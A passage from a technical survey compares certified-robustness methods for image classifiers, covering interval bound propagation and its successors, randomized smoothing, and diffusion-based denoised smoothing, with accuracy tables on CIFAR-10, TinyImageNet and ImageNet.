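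They also measured how close the IBP bounds are to exact. Using a locally linear version of the network, they divided the width of the tightest possible interval by the width of the IBP interval. A ratio near 1 requires strong constraints on the weights. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios close to 0, while networks trained for large radii had much higher ratios. The best training for 2/255 therefore constrains the weights much less than the best training for 8/255.

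### From pure bounds to mixed training objectives

Wong and Kolter (2018) used a tighter bound than IBP. When the input to a ReLU can be negative or positive, the ReLU's graph is a bent line, and they enclosed it in a triangle whose upper edge joins the line's two ends. This preserves some of h₂'s dependence on the inputs. In the two-neuron network, h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε, so the margin is at least 0.35 − 3ε, which lies between IBP's bound and the true minimum.

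Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. Mao and colleagues cite research that attributes this to a training loss that is less smooth, discontinuous and highly sensitive to small changes in the weights. CROWN-IBP compromises by using IBP for the intermediate layers and linear bounds for the final output. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.1% vs. 56.0%) but lower at 8/255 (32.6% vs. 35.3%).

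Newer methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP no longer train with a loss that is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. SABR runs an attack to find a nearly worst-case image, then applies IBP to a small box around that image instead of the whole allowed region. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on an attacked image and the IBP loss.

The best weighting changes greatly with the radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gave the IBP loss a weight of 0.4% at 2/255 and 50% at 8/255 when training MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. For SABR, the box's radius was 1% of the permitted radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255.

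De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The certified network is trained to keep its internal features close to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which instead trains the network to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one, and adds an ordinary IBP loss.

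Networks trained in these ways need a stronger verifier afterwards. The standard technique, branch and bound, splits a ReLU whose input can have either sign into two cases and bounds each separately. In the two-neuron network, the cases are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. The margin is 2x₂ − 0.65 in the first and x₁ + x₂ − 0.65 in the second, and both are at least 0.35 − 2ε, the exact minimum. But k such ReLUs can require up to 2^k cases, so verification is slow unless training has left few of these ReLUs.

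### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

All the networks in the next table have the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, which reaches 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Accuracies are percentages, and radii are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 | 57.1 | 48.3 | 32.6 |
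| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

The first four rows come from the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, who tuned each method equally carefully. At 2/255, SABR and the three methods below it have clean accuracy 10 to 14 points higher than IBP and certified accuracy 8 to 9 points higher. At 8/255, their clean accuracy is 4 to 7 points higher, but their certified accuracy barely differs from that of well-tuned IBP.

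The differences among the last three rows are too small to establish an order. Over six training runs, CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 8/255 averaged 35.05%, with a confidence interval of half a point either way. De Palma also notes that researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the test images, so all of these results are probably slightly too high.

The best certified models lose about 10 to 12 points of accuracy at 2/255 and 36 to 38 points at 8/255. Comparing them with adversarially trained networks suggests how much of this loss comes from making a network robust and how much from making its robustness provable. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent. TinyImageNet contains 64×64 photographs in 200 classes.

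| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 | 91.3 | 48.0 |
| Adversarial, no certificate | 88.7 | 78.7 | 46.8 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 55.1 | 43.8 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 2.6 points at 2/255, and the certified network loses another 7.1 points. At 8/255 the two losses are 12.6 and 23.6 points. In all three settings, the second loss, which comes from making robustness provable, is roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the total. This split is approximate because adversarial training leaves many images open to attack.

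Part of the remaining gap comes from the verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a report on a contest between such programs, includes a benchmark built from recent certified networks. The organizers sorted its problems by how long a leading program took to solve them, with a separate category for those it could not solve in the time allowed. They describe verification as a growing computational bottleneck for certified training.

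Faster verifiers could raise certified accuracy only by a limited amount. Strong attacks fail on 68.4% of images for the AD-CERT network trained at 2/255, and its certified accuracy is 65.1%, so a perfect verifier would add at most 3.3 points. CC-Dist could gain about 6 points at that radius. At 8/255, a perfect verifier would add at most 0.9 points for AD-CERT, so the loss there comes almost entirely from the network itself.

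Some images also seem to be hard for every method. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks, each trained differently, on the 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.3. All six failed to certify the same 452 images. If their failures had been independent, they would have had almost none in common.

### Proved limits of interval analysis

The stagnation at 8/255 raises the question of whether IBP is inherently too weak. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that, for any network that classifies three points, there is a true statement about its robustness at those points that IBP cannot prove. They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below half the distance between neighbouring points, they constructed a set of points that no such network can classify with IBP certificates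 at that radius. The construction needs more points as the radius shrinks.

Baader, Müller and colleagues extended the question to tighter methods in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024). For some convex functions of one variable, no ReLU network has exact IBP bounds. Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more of these functions, but even the triangle relaxation cannot do so for some simple functions of several variables, however the network is built.

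The function max(x₁, x₂) illustrates the difficulty. A network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output can be at most 0.6, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.7 and IBP gives 0.8.

These theorems do not show that 36% is close to a ceiling on certified accuracy at 8/255, for three reasons.

- They concern exact bounds or particular sets of points, and a classifier needs only bounds tight enough to keep the correct class ahead. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already proved in 2020 that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired while its IBP bounds are also nearly exact. Such a network may be enormous, however, and nothing guarantees that training would find it.
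- Current methods use IBP only during training. The final certificate comes from branch and bound, which is exact if it has enough time.
- SortNet, a Lipschitz network, has 54.8% clean accuracy and 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255, so the figure of 36% is not a limit for deterministic methods in general.

De Palma cites the advantage of Lipschitz networks at this radius as a reason to suspect that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations there. This conjecture is based on experiments, and the theorems are compatible with it but do not prove it.

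### The ℓ2 comparison on the same small network

When Cohen and colleagues used the same small residual network for smoothing and a deterministic method, smoothing did better at all but the smallest ℓ2 radii. The deterministic method, from Wong and colleagues (2018), was a successor to Wong and Kolter's relaxation, and its training had driven many of the weights to zero.

Since the architecture was the same, the difference must have come from the training and the certificate. Smoothing does not have to constrain the weights, because its certificate does not use them. At the smallest radii, the deterministic network probably did better because the noise in smoothing reduces accuracy no matter how small a radius the user needs.

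This result is weak evidence about current bound propagation, which constrains weights far less at small radii. The experiment also has no direct successor, because recent work on bound propagation has concentrated on ℓ∞. Mao and colleagues restricted their benchmark to ℓ∞ because they considered no deterministic training method scalable for other norms, though Lipschitz networks now scale for ℓ2.

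### Smoothing and bound propagation in ℓ∞

Salman and colleagues converted the ℓ2 certificates of their adversarially trained smoothed classifiers to ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Their best model at that radius had 86.2% clean accuracy and 68.2% certified accuracy. For comparison, they listed deterministic results of 68.3% clean and 53.9% certified accuracy for a single network from Wong and Kolter, and 70.2% and 50.0% for IBP. An ensemble from Wong and Kolter had 63.6% certified accuracy but only 64.1% clean accuracy.

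For 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, Salman and colleagues report at most 24% certified accuracy for models trained without extra data, and one model that reaches 24% has 47% clean accuracy. The next table compares these results with those of the newest bound-propagation models.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
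| Smoothing, 2019 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 47 | 24 |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

At 2/255, the 2019 smoothed model still has higher clean and certified accuracy than both 2026 bound-propagation models. But at 8/255, bound propagation leads by 7 to 8 points in clean accuracy and nearly 12 points in certified accuracy.

Smoothing's lead at 2/255 probably depends on extra data. Salman and colleagues chose the best of their models at that radius, and some of these used ImageNet pretraining or 500,000 additional unlabelled images. Without extra data, their best certified accuracy was 73% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 58% at 0.5. Linear interpolation gives about 62% at 0.435, slightly below the deterministic models. The two approaches are about equal at this radius if they use the same data.

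Smoothing also benefits from a larger network, since the smoothed models have 110 layers and the deterministically certified networks have seven. An undefended residual network of the kind cited earlier reaches 95.5%, so the smoothed model loses about 9 points of clean accuracy at 2/255, compared with 10 for CC-Dist and 12 for AD-CERT. Much of the difference in clean accuracy thus comes from the choice of network rather than from a smaller drop in accuracy.

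Deterministic methods still have higher certified accuracy than later smoothed models at 8/255. The ten-network ensemble of Horváth and colleagues had 52.4% clean accuracy and certified 30.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. Its certified accuracy at 1.74 cannot be higher, and even 30.4% is below the deterministic figures by more than the sampling error.

Smoothing falls behind quickly as the radius grows because the base classifier has to either label more of the noisy copies correctly or handle more noise. With σ = 0.25, it has to label about 96% of the copies correctly to certify 2/255. To certify 8/255, it needs the same 96% with σ = 1.00, where the noise removes nearly half the clean accuracy, or 99.97% with σ = 0.50. Between the two radii, certified accuracy falls by 44 points for smoothing and 29 for bound propagation.

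The reversal on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the 2020 theorems but does not test them, because it occurs at a fixed image size as the radius grows, while the theorems describe how the noise must grow with the number of pixel values. The theorems suggest that smoothing should fall behind at a smaller ℓ∞ radius on larger images, unless higher resolution makes up for the extra noise. Testing this would require evaluating both kinds of model on the same large images at several radii.

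### TinyImageNet and ImageNet

On TinyImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, AD-CERT has 40.1% clean accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy, CC-Dist has 43.8% and 27.9%, and pure IBP has 26.8% and 19.8%. CC-Dist's clean accuracy is only about 4 points below the undefended network's 48.0%, so most of its errors are not due to certification. Neither Salman and colleagues nor the bound-propagation papers report a smoothed model on this dataset. To certify this ℓ∞ radius, smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, the same as for 2/255 on CIFAR-10, because halving the ℓ∞ radius exactly offsets the doubled height and width of the images. Smoothing should therefore be competitive on TinyImageNet.

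The largest dataset with bound-propagation results is the full thousand-class ImageNet, reduced to 64×64 pixels. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, CC-Dist averages 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy. Its adversarially trained teacher reaches only 40.3% clean accuracy. Training took De Palma roughly four days on one graphics card, and verification took about twelve days.

Smoothing has been far more accurate on full-size ImageNet. Salman and colleagues' model with 54.6% clean accuracy certifies 38.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which they present as an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. That ℓ∞ radius actually requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, so the true figure is slightly lower. This conversion is too small an error to explain a lead over bound propagation of 26 points in clean accuracy and 24 points in certified accuracy. The two tasks also differ in resolution, and the smoothed model uses a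 50-layer network that bound propagation cannot yet handle.

Smoothing does better here despite the high dimension because the radius is so small. A noise level of σ = 0.50 is enough for 1/255, and the larger images can still be classified well with that much noise. At 2/255 the required ℓ2 radius is 3.04. Salman and colleagues certify 17% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.5, which covers 2/255, but their models label fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly. At 8/255 smoothing would need more than three times the largest noise level they used, and none of the bound-propagation papers reports ImageNet results at that radius.

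## Denoisers and the ImageNet tradeoff, 2020 to 2026

The smoothed classifiers of 2019 needed a separate base classifier, trained on noisy images, for each noise level σ, and their clean accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply as σ rose. Starting in 2020, several groups instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from an image, in front of an ordinary classifier. By 2022 this had raised clean accuracy by 16 to 20 points at each noise level, although much of the gain came from using a better classifier.

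### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian noise to copies of an image, as usual in randomized smoothing, then passed each copy through a denoiser and a pretrained classifier that had not been trained on noisy images.

The 2019 theorem still applies because it allows the base classifier f to be any function from noisy images to labels, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. A bad denoiser lowers p_A and therefore the certified radius, but it cannot make the certificate false. The guarantee covers the combined system's vote over noisy images, not the original classifier, which is as easy to attack as before.

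Earlier defences also cleaned images before classifying them, but stronger attacks broke these methods. The earlier defences tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, whereas the denoiser in denoised smoothing only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. The standard objective minimizes the squared difference between the denoised image and the original. They also used a stability objective, which trains the denoiser to make the classifier give both images the same label. On ImageNet they trained with the squared difference first and then the stability objective, which produced strange artefacts in the images but raised certified accuracy. When they treated the classifier's weights as secret, they tuned the denoiser on other classifiers instead.

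The table gives certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in per cent, with the clean accuracy of the same model in brackets.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 62 (70) | 52 (70) | 39 (62) | 29 (50) |
| Ordinary, no denoiser | 32 (49) | 4 (12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Denoiser tuned on other classifiers | 48 (69) | 31 (56) | 12 (34) | 4 (30) |
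| Denoiser tuned on this classifier | 50 (67) | 33 (60) | 14 (38) | 6 (38) |

The denoiser made smoothing work for an ordinary network, but noise training was much better, especially at large radii. At radius 1, the noise-trained network's clean accuracy was 24 percentage points higher and its certified accuracy was 25 points higher. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Salman and colleagues could use the stability objective from the start. At radius 0.25, they certified 56% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 59% for noise training.

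The main attraction of denoised smoothing in 2020 was that it could be applied to classifiers that could not be retrained. Salman and colleagues tested it on four commercial image-recognition services, using 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. With so few copies, no image can have a certified radius above 0.375 at σ = 0.25. Tuning a denoiser also took a lot of computation, about 51 hours on four graphics cards for ResNet-50.

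### Matching the noise to a diffusion timestep

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoisers with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reverse the gradual addition of noise. During training, the model receives images of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where x is the original image, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and t is the timestep. As t increases, α_t falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades and the noise grows. From x_t and t the model estimates the original image.

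Randomized smoothing adds noise of standard deviation s to an image without scaling the image down. Multiplying the noisy image by √α_t gives it the form a diffusion denoiser expects if the scaled noise has standard deviation √(1 − α_t), which requires s² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

Diffusion models scale pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so noise of σ on the usual scale is noise of 2σ for the model. With σ on the 0-to-1 scale, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, write it, the condition is

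(2σ)² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or α_t = 1/(1 + 4σ²).

Carlini and colleagues write the formula without the 2 because they measure the noise on the model's scale, and they halve the certified radius afterwards.

For σ = 0.25, α_t is 1/1.25 = 0.8. On the model's scale, the noise in the image has a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the image by √0.8 = 0.894 reduces this to 0.447, which equals √(1 − 0.8). The last step is to find the timestep at which α_t equals 0.8. In one common schedule, α_t is approximately cos²(πt/2T), where T is the total number of steps.

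| σ (pixels from 0 to 1) | Noise on the model's scale | α_t | t/T in the cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Leaving out the factor of 2 would give α_t = 0.94 for σ = 0.25, so the model would denoise the image as if it contained half its actual noise.

A single diffusion model covers all noise levels, so changing σ requires no retraining. It also denoises better than a model trained on one noise level. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and classified the denoised images with the same pretrained network. At σ = 0.50, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Accuracy with the full-range model was also higher than with the single-level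 model by 6.5 points at σ = 0.25 and 9.3 points at σ = 1.00. These results contradict the earlier assumption that each noise level needs its own model, at least for denoisers.

### Why one denoising step is enough

A diffusion model generates a picture in many small steps. In each step it estimates the finished image, then mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and some fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate and classify it.

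Zhang and colleagues proved that this first estimate approximates the average of all images that could have produced the noisy copy, weighted by their probability. The full process instead draws one of those images at random. Suppose a noisy copy came from a photograph of a wolf with probability 0.6 and from one of a husky with probability 0.4. One step returns a blend with 60% weight on the wolf, while the full process returns a sharp wolf 60% of the time and a sharp husky otherwise.

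In Carlini and colleagues' examples at σ = 1.00, images denoised in one step are blurry but mostly faithful to the originals. Images from the full process have fine detail, but some of it was not in the original, which can lead the classifier to predict a different object. Carlini and colleagues argue that each extra step destroys information because it adds new noise. One step also takes hundreds of times less compute, which matters because certification uses thousands of noisy copies of each image.

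More denoising steps can improve accuracy if they add no randomness. Carlini and colleagues, whose main results use one step, also tried a deterministic sampler that takes 18 steps and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 81.3% to 85.0% at σ = 0.25 and from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.00. With a larger pretrained classifier, accuracy at σ = 1.00 rose only from 50.8% to 54.0%.

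### ImageNet accuracy at each noise level

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-L, a 305-million-parameter classifier pretrained on a larger set of labelled images, without changing either model. BEiT-L has 88.6% accuracy without a defence. The table gives their certified accuracy in per cent for each σ, with the 2019 result of Cohen and colleagues in brackets.

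| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 (67) | 71.1 (49) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 77.1 (57) | 67.8 (46) | 54.3 (37) | 38.1 (29) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 (44) | 50.0 (38) | 42.0 (33) | 35.5 (26) | 29.5 (19) | 13.1 (12) |

The best-σ curve understates the σ = 0.50 model. At radius 0.5 the curve uses the σ = 0.25 model, but the σ = 0.50 model certifies only 3.3 points less there and also certifies more than half of all images at radius 1. Its clean accuracy is 77.1%, higher than that of any smoothed ImageNet classifier in 2019 at any of these noise levels. Doubling σ again lowers clean accuracy by 17 points.

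At radius 3 the gain over 2019 nearly disappears, and some noise-trained models are clearly better. DRT, a method for training ensembles, certifies 23.4% of images at that radius with 49.8% clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds false content under heavy noise. Using fewer noisy copies probably contributes too, since they used 10,000 per image on ImageNet and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. Certifying a radius of 3 at σ = 1.00 allows at most three of 10,000 copies (0.03%) to get a different label, compared with about 100 of 100,000 (0.1%). The limit is also stricter with fewer copies at radius 1.5 and σ = 0.50, so the table understates the denoiser's advantage at both radii.

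### What the stronger classifier contributed

The 2019 classifiers and BEiT-L have very different baseline accuracies, so the next table compares each with an undefended network. For 2019, this is again Lecuyer and colleagues' network, which has 77.5% accuracy.

| σ | Accuracy cost, 2019 | Accuracy cost, denoiser and BEiT-L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.50 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.00 | 33.5 | 28.6 |

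The better undefended classifier accounts for 11 points of the gain in clean accuracy at every noise level. The remaining 5 to 9 points come from a smaller drop in accuracy from smoothing. The denoiser may not be the only reason for this smaller drop, because a classifier pretrained on more data may also classify imperfectly denoised images more accurately.

Testing a weaker classifier with the same denoiser helps to separate these effects. In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a Wide-ResNet trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, with 81.5% undefended accuracy. At σ = 0.25, its clean accuracy with one-step denoising was 73%, a drop of 8.5 points. This accuracy is 6 points above the 2019 network's and 10 below BEiT-L's, so most of the gain at this noise level came from the classifier. The evidence is rough. All figures in this comparison are whole percentages,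 which suggests a test on about 100 images and a standard error of more than 4 points.

Carlini and colleagues did a more careful ablation on CIFAR-10. They tested a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a large ImageNet collection, each with and without fine-tuning on denoised images. The diffusion model was also trained only on CIFAR-10. All figures are in per cent, and the first row repeats the 2019 results.

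| Base classifier | Undefended | Clean, σ = 0.25 | Certified at 0.5, σ = 0.25 | Clean, σ = 0.50 | Certified at 1.0, σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained, no denoiser | 95.5 | 77 | 42 | 66 | 22 |
| Denoiser, Wide-ResNet | 95.2 | 83.8 | 55.7 | 65.8 | 26.1 |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 95.2 | 85.9 | 63.8 | 74.5 | 36.4 |
| Denoiser, ViT | 97.9 | 88.1 | 63.0 | 77.0 | 32.1 |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned ViT | 97.9 | 91.2 | 65.5 | 81.5 | 35.5 |

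Without extra data or fine-tuning, the denoiser gained 7 points of clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and nothing at σ = 0.50. At σ = 1.00 it was worse than noise training, with 33.2% clean accuracy compared with 47%. With fine-tuning, the Wide-ResNet gained almost 9 points at σ = 0.50. It nearly matched the ViT that had extra data but no fine-tuning, and its certified accuracy was higher at radius 1. Extra data and fine-tuning can therefore partly replace each other, since both help the classifier handle the unusual images that a denoiser produces.

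About 9 of the 14 points of clean accuracy gained over 2019 at σ = 0.25, and 8.5 of the 15.5 points at σ = 0.50, needed no extra data. But the Wide-ResNet is also a stronger network than the 2019 one. When Zhang and colleagues used the same 110-layer architecture for both methods, the denoiser with an ordinary classifier reached 79.0% clean accuracy and noise training reached 75.0%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.8% with the denoiser and 42.8% with noise training.

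The most useful control for ImageNet would be a BEiT-L fine-tuned on noisy images and smoothed without a denoiser. Carlini and colleagues compared their system with published smoothing results, mostly from much smaller networks, so it is unclear from their table how much of the system's lead this control would have matched.

### Voting over several denoised images

DensePure uses the randomness that Carlini and colleagues avoided. For each noisy copy, Xiao and colleagues run a ten-step version of the random denoising process 40 times, classify all 40 results and keep the most common label. The smoothed classifier then takes its usual vote over the noisy copies. The theorem still holds because it allows f to be random, with p_A covering the randomness of both the noise and the denoising.

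In the wolf and husky example, a single random draw gives a wolf 60% of the time, while a vote over 40 draws does so about 87% of the time. The vote turns a small lead among the possible originals into a consistent label, which raises p_A. This fits Xiao and colleagues' ablation, in which taking more denoising steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without the vote.

On ImageNet, they used the same diffusion model and classifier as Carlini and colleagues, and reran the one-step method for comparison. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

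| Radius | One step: clean | One step: certified | DensePure: clean | DensePure: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 77.8 |
| 1.0 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 1.5 | 77.2 | 47.0 | 80.2 | 54.6 |
| 2.0 | 64.6 | 31.0 | 67.8 | 42.2 |
| 3.0 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 67.8 | 25.8 |

The one-step figures here are up to 9 points higher than those Carlini and colleagues published for the same method. The difference is largest at radii 1.5 and 3.0, where the number of noisy copies matters most, so a different sample size may explain part of it. DensePure should be compared with the repeated run, over which it gains 4 to 11 points of certified accuracy and 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy. Relative to BEiT-L, it loses 4.6 points of accuracy at σ = 0.25, 8.4 at 0.50 and 20.8 at 1.00, the smallest losses in the comparison.

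Diffusion denoising requires a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues timed one-step denoising of 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image at 553 seconds, and classifying them with a ResNet-50 at 11 seconds. DensePure runs the diffusion model 400 times per noisy copy. At the same speed, denoising 10,000 copies of one image would take about 61 hours. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that ten votes of two steps each, or 20 runs per copy, still give useful certificates.

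DiffSmooth repeats the classification instead of the denoising. After one denoising step, Zhang and colleagues add weaker noise to several copies of the denoised image, classify them with a noise-trained classifier and average the scores. By their timings, about 50 extra classifications take as long as one denoising step. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for 110-layer networks without extra data, using the best noise level at each radius.

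| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training alone | 75.0 | 42.8 | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Adversarial training alone | 73.6 | 57.2 | 37.6 | 28.8 |
| Denoiser, ordinary classifier | 79.0 | 45.8 | 25.0 | 11.0 |
| DiffSmooth, noise-trained classifier | 78.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| DiffSmooth, adversarially trained classifier | 82.8 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 32.0 |

DiffSmooth combines the two approaches, raising the adversarially trained classifier's clean accuracy by 9 points and its certified accuracy at every radius, whereas a denoiser with an ordinary classifier has lower certified accuracy than noise training at radius 1.5. Zhang and colleagues found that placing a denoiser in front of a noise-trained classifier worked less well without the second round of noise.

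On ImageNet they report raising certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%, close to DensePure's 54.6%. They also report 48.2% at radius 1.0. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the 53.0% and 48.2% must come from different classifiers, or one of them is misprinted. They did test both a ResNet-50 and a BEiT-L on ImageNet.

### Fine-tuning and diffusion classifiers

Denoised images differ slightly from natural images, so an obvious improvement is to fine-tune either the classifier or the denoiser to suit the other. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images with an objective that depends on the classifier's confidence. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), Jeong and Shin instead calibrate the diffusion model, and also combine several noise levels in one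 system. Sun and colleagues (2025) also use one-step diffusion denoising, and report further ImageNet gains from choosing σ separately for each image.

A diffusion model that accepts a class label as an extra input can replace the classifier. For each class, the model predicts the noise in the image given that label, and the output is the class with the smallest error. This avoids passing odd-looking images to a separate classifier, and the smoothing theorem applies as it does to any other base classifier f. But each noisy copy of an image needs at least one run of the diffusion model per class. With ImageNet's thousand classes and the speed that Zhang and colleagues measured, 10,000 noisy copies of one image would take more than six days.

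### What denoising cannot restore

A denoiser cannot add information about the original image, because its output depends only on the noisy copy and perhaps some random numbers. The best possible classifier of noisy images is therefore at least as accurate as any denoiser followed by a classifier. Denoised smoothing beats noise training in practice because diffusion models and large classifiers have learned more about images than a ResNet-50 learns from noisy ImageNet photographs.

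When the noise hides the original, the denoiser fills the gap with whatever is common in its training data. Xiao and colleagues' analysis makes this exact for an idealized denoiser that returns the single most probable original. The probability of an image x, given a noisy copy z, is proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²),

where p(x) describes how common images like x are. At small σ, the exponential dominates and the denoiser returns the image nearest to z. At large σ, the exponential varies little and p(x) decides.

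If two images of different classes are equally common and lie at ℓ2 distance 2 from each other, the denoiser switches from one to the other halfway between them, at distance 1 from each. If one is ten times as common as the other, the switching point moves towards the rarer image by σ² ln(10)/2.

| σ | Distance from the rare image at which the denoiser switches |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
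| 1.00 | −0.15 |

The negative value means that, at σ = 1.00, the denoiser would return the common image even if the noisy copy equaled the rare image exactly. The classifier then receives a clear picture of the wrong class. If this happens for most noisy copies, the smoothed classifier predicts the wrong class with high confidence. If the false content varies from copy to copy, the correct class may still win the vote, but with a smaller p_A and so a smaller radius.

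Not all of the remaining loss is of this kind. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, the deterministic sampler recovered 18 points that the Wide-ResNet had lost with the one-step method. Both methods started from the same noisy images, so the noise had not destroyed the information needed to recover at least that much accuracy. The remaining loss on ImageNet seems harder to recover. At σ = 1.00, DensePure ran the diffusion model 400 times as often as the one-step method and gained 3 points of clean accuracy, which left it almost 21 points below the undefended classifier. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues measured how much of that gap a better denoiser could close.

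## Choosing the noise level for each image

An ordinary smoothed classifier uses the same σ for every image, so no single model does well at both small and large radii. Noise chosen to certify easy images at a radius of 2 also makes hard images harder to classify, even though they could never be certified at that radius.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, counted how often the 2019 CIFAR-10 procedure abstained and how often it gave a wrong label.

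| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

Accuracy falls by 34 points between the first row and the last, and abstentions account for 25 of those points. A classifier with less noise might label many of those images correctly, so choosing σ separately for each image could recover some of the lost accuracy.

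### Why σ cannot simply follow the image

The 2019 theorem compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ and assumes the same σ for both. If σ depends on the image, an attacker who changes the image can also change σ, so the theorem no longer applies. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes the same objection to methods whose noise varies with the image and the attack.

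Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample with two-dimensional inputs. The base classifier returns class 1 within a distance of 1 from the origin and class 0 everywhere else. For each input, the rule searches for the σ that gives the largest certified radius, as several methods from 2020 and 2021 did. At a point 50 away from the origin, the radius keeps growing with σ. At σ = 20, only about 0.005% of noisy copies land in the class 1 disc, and the formula gives a radius of 77. The origin lies inside that radius, so it should also get class 0. But a search at the origin that starts from σ = 0.25 reduces σ further and returns class 1. The certificate is correct for a classifier that uses σ = 20 everywhere, not for one that chooses σ for each input.

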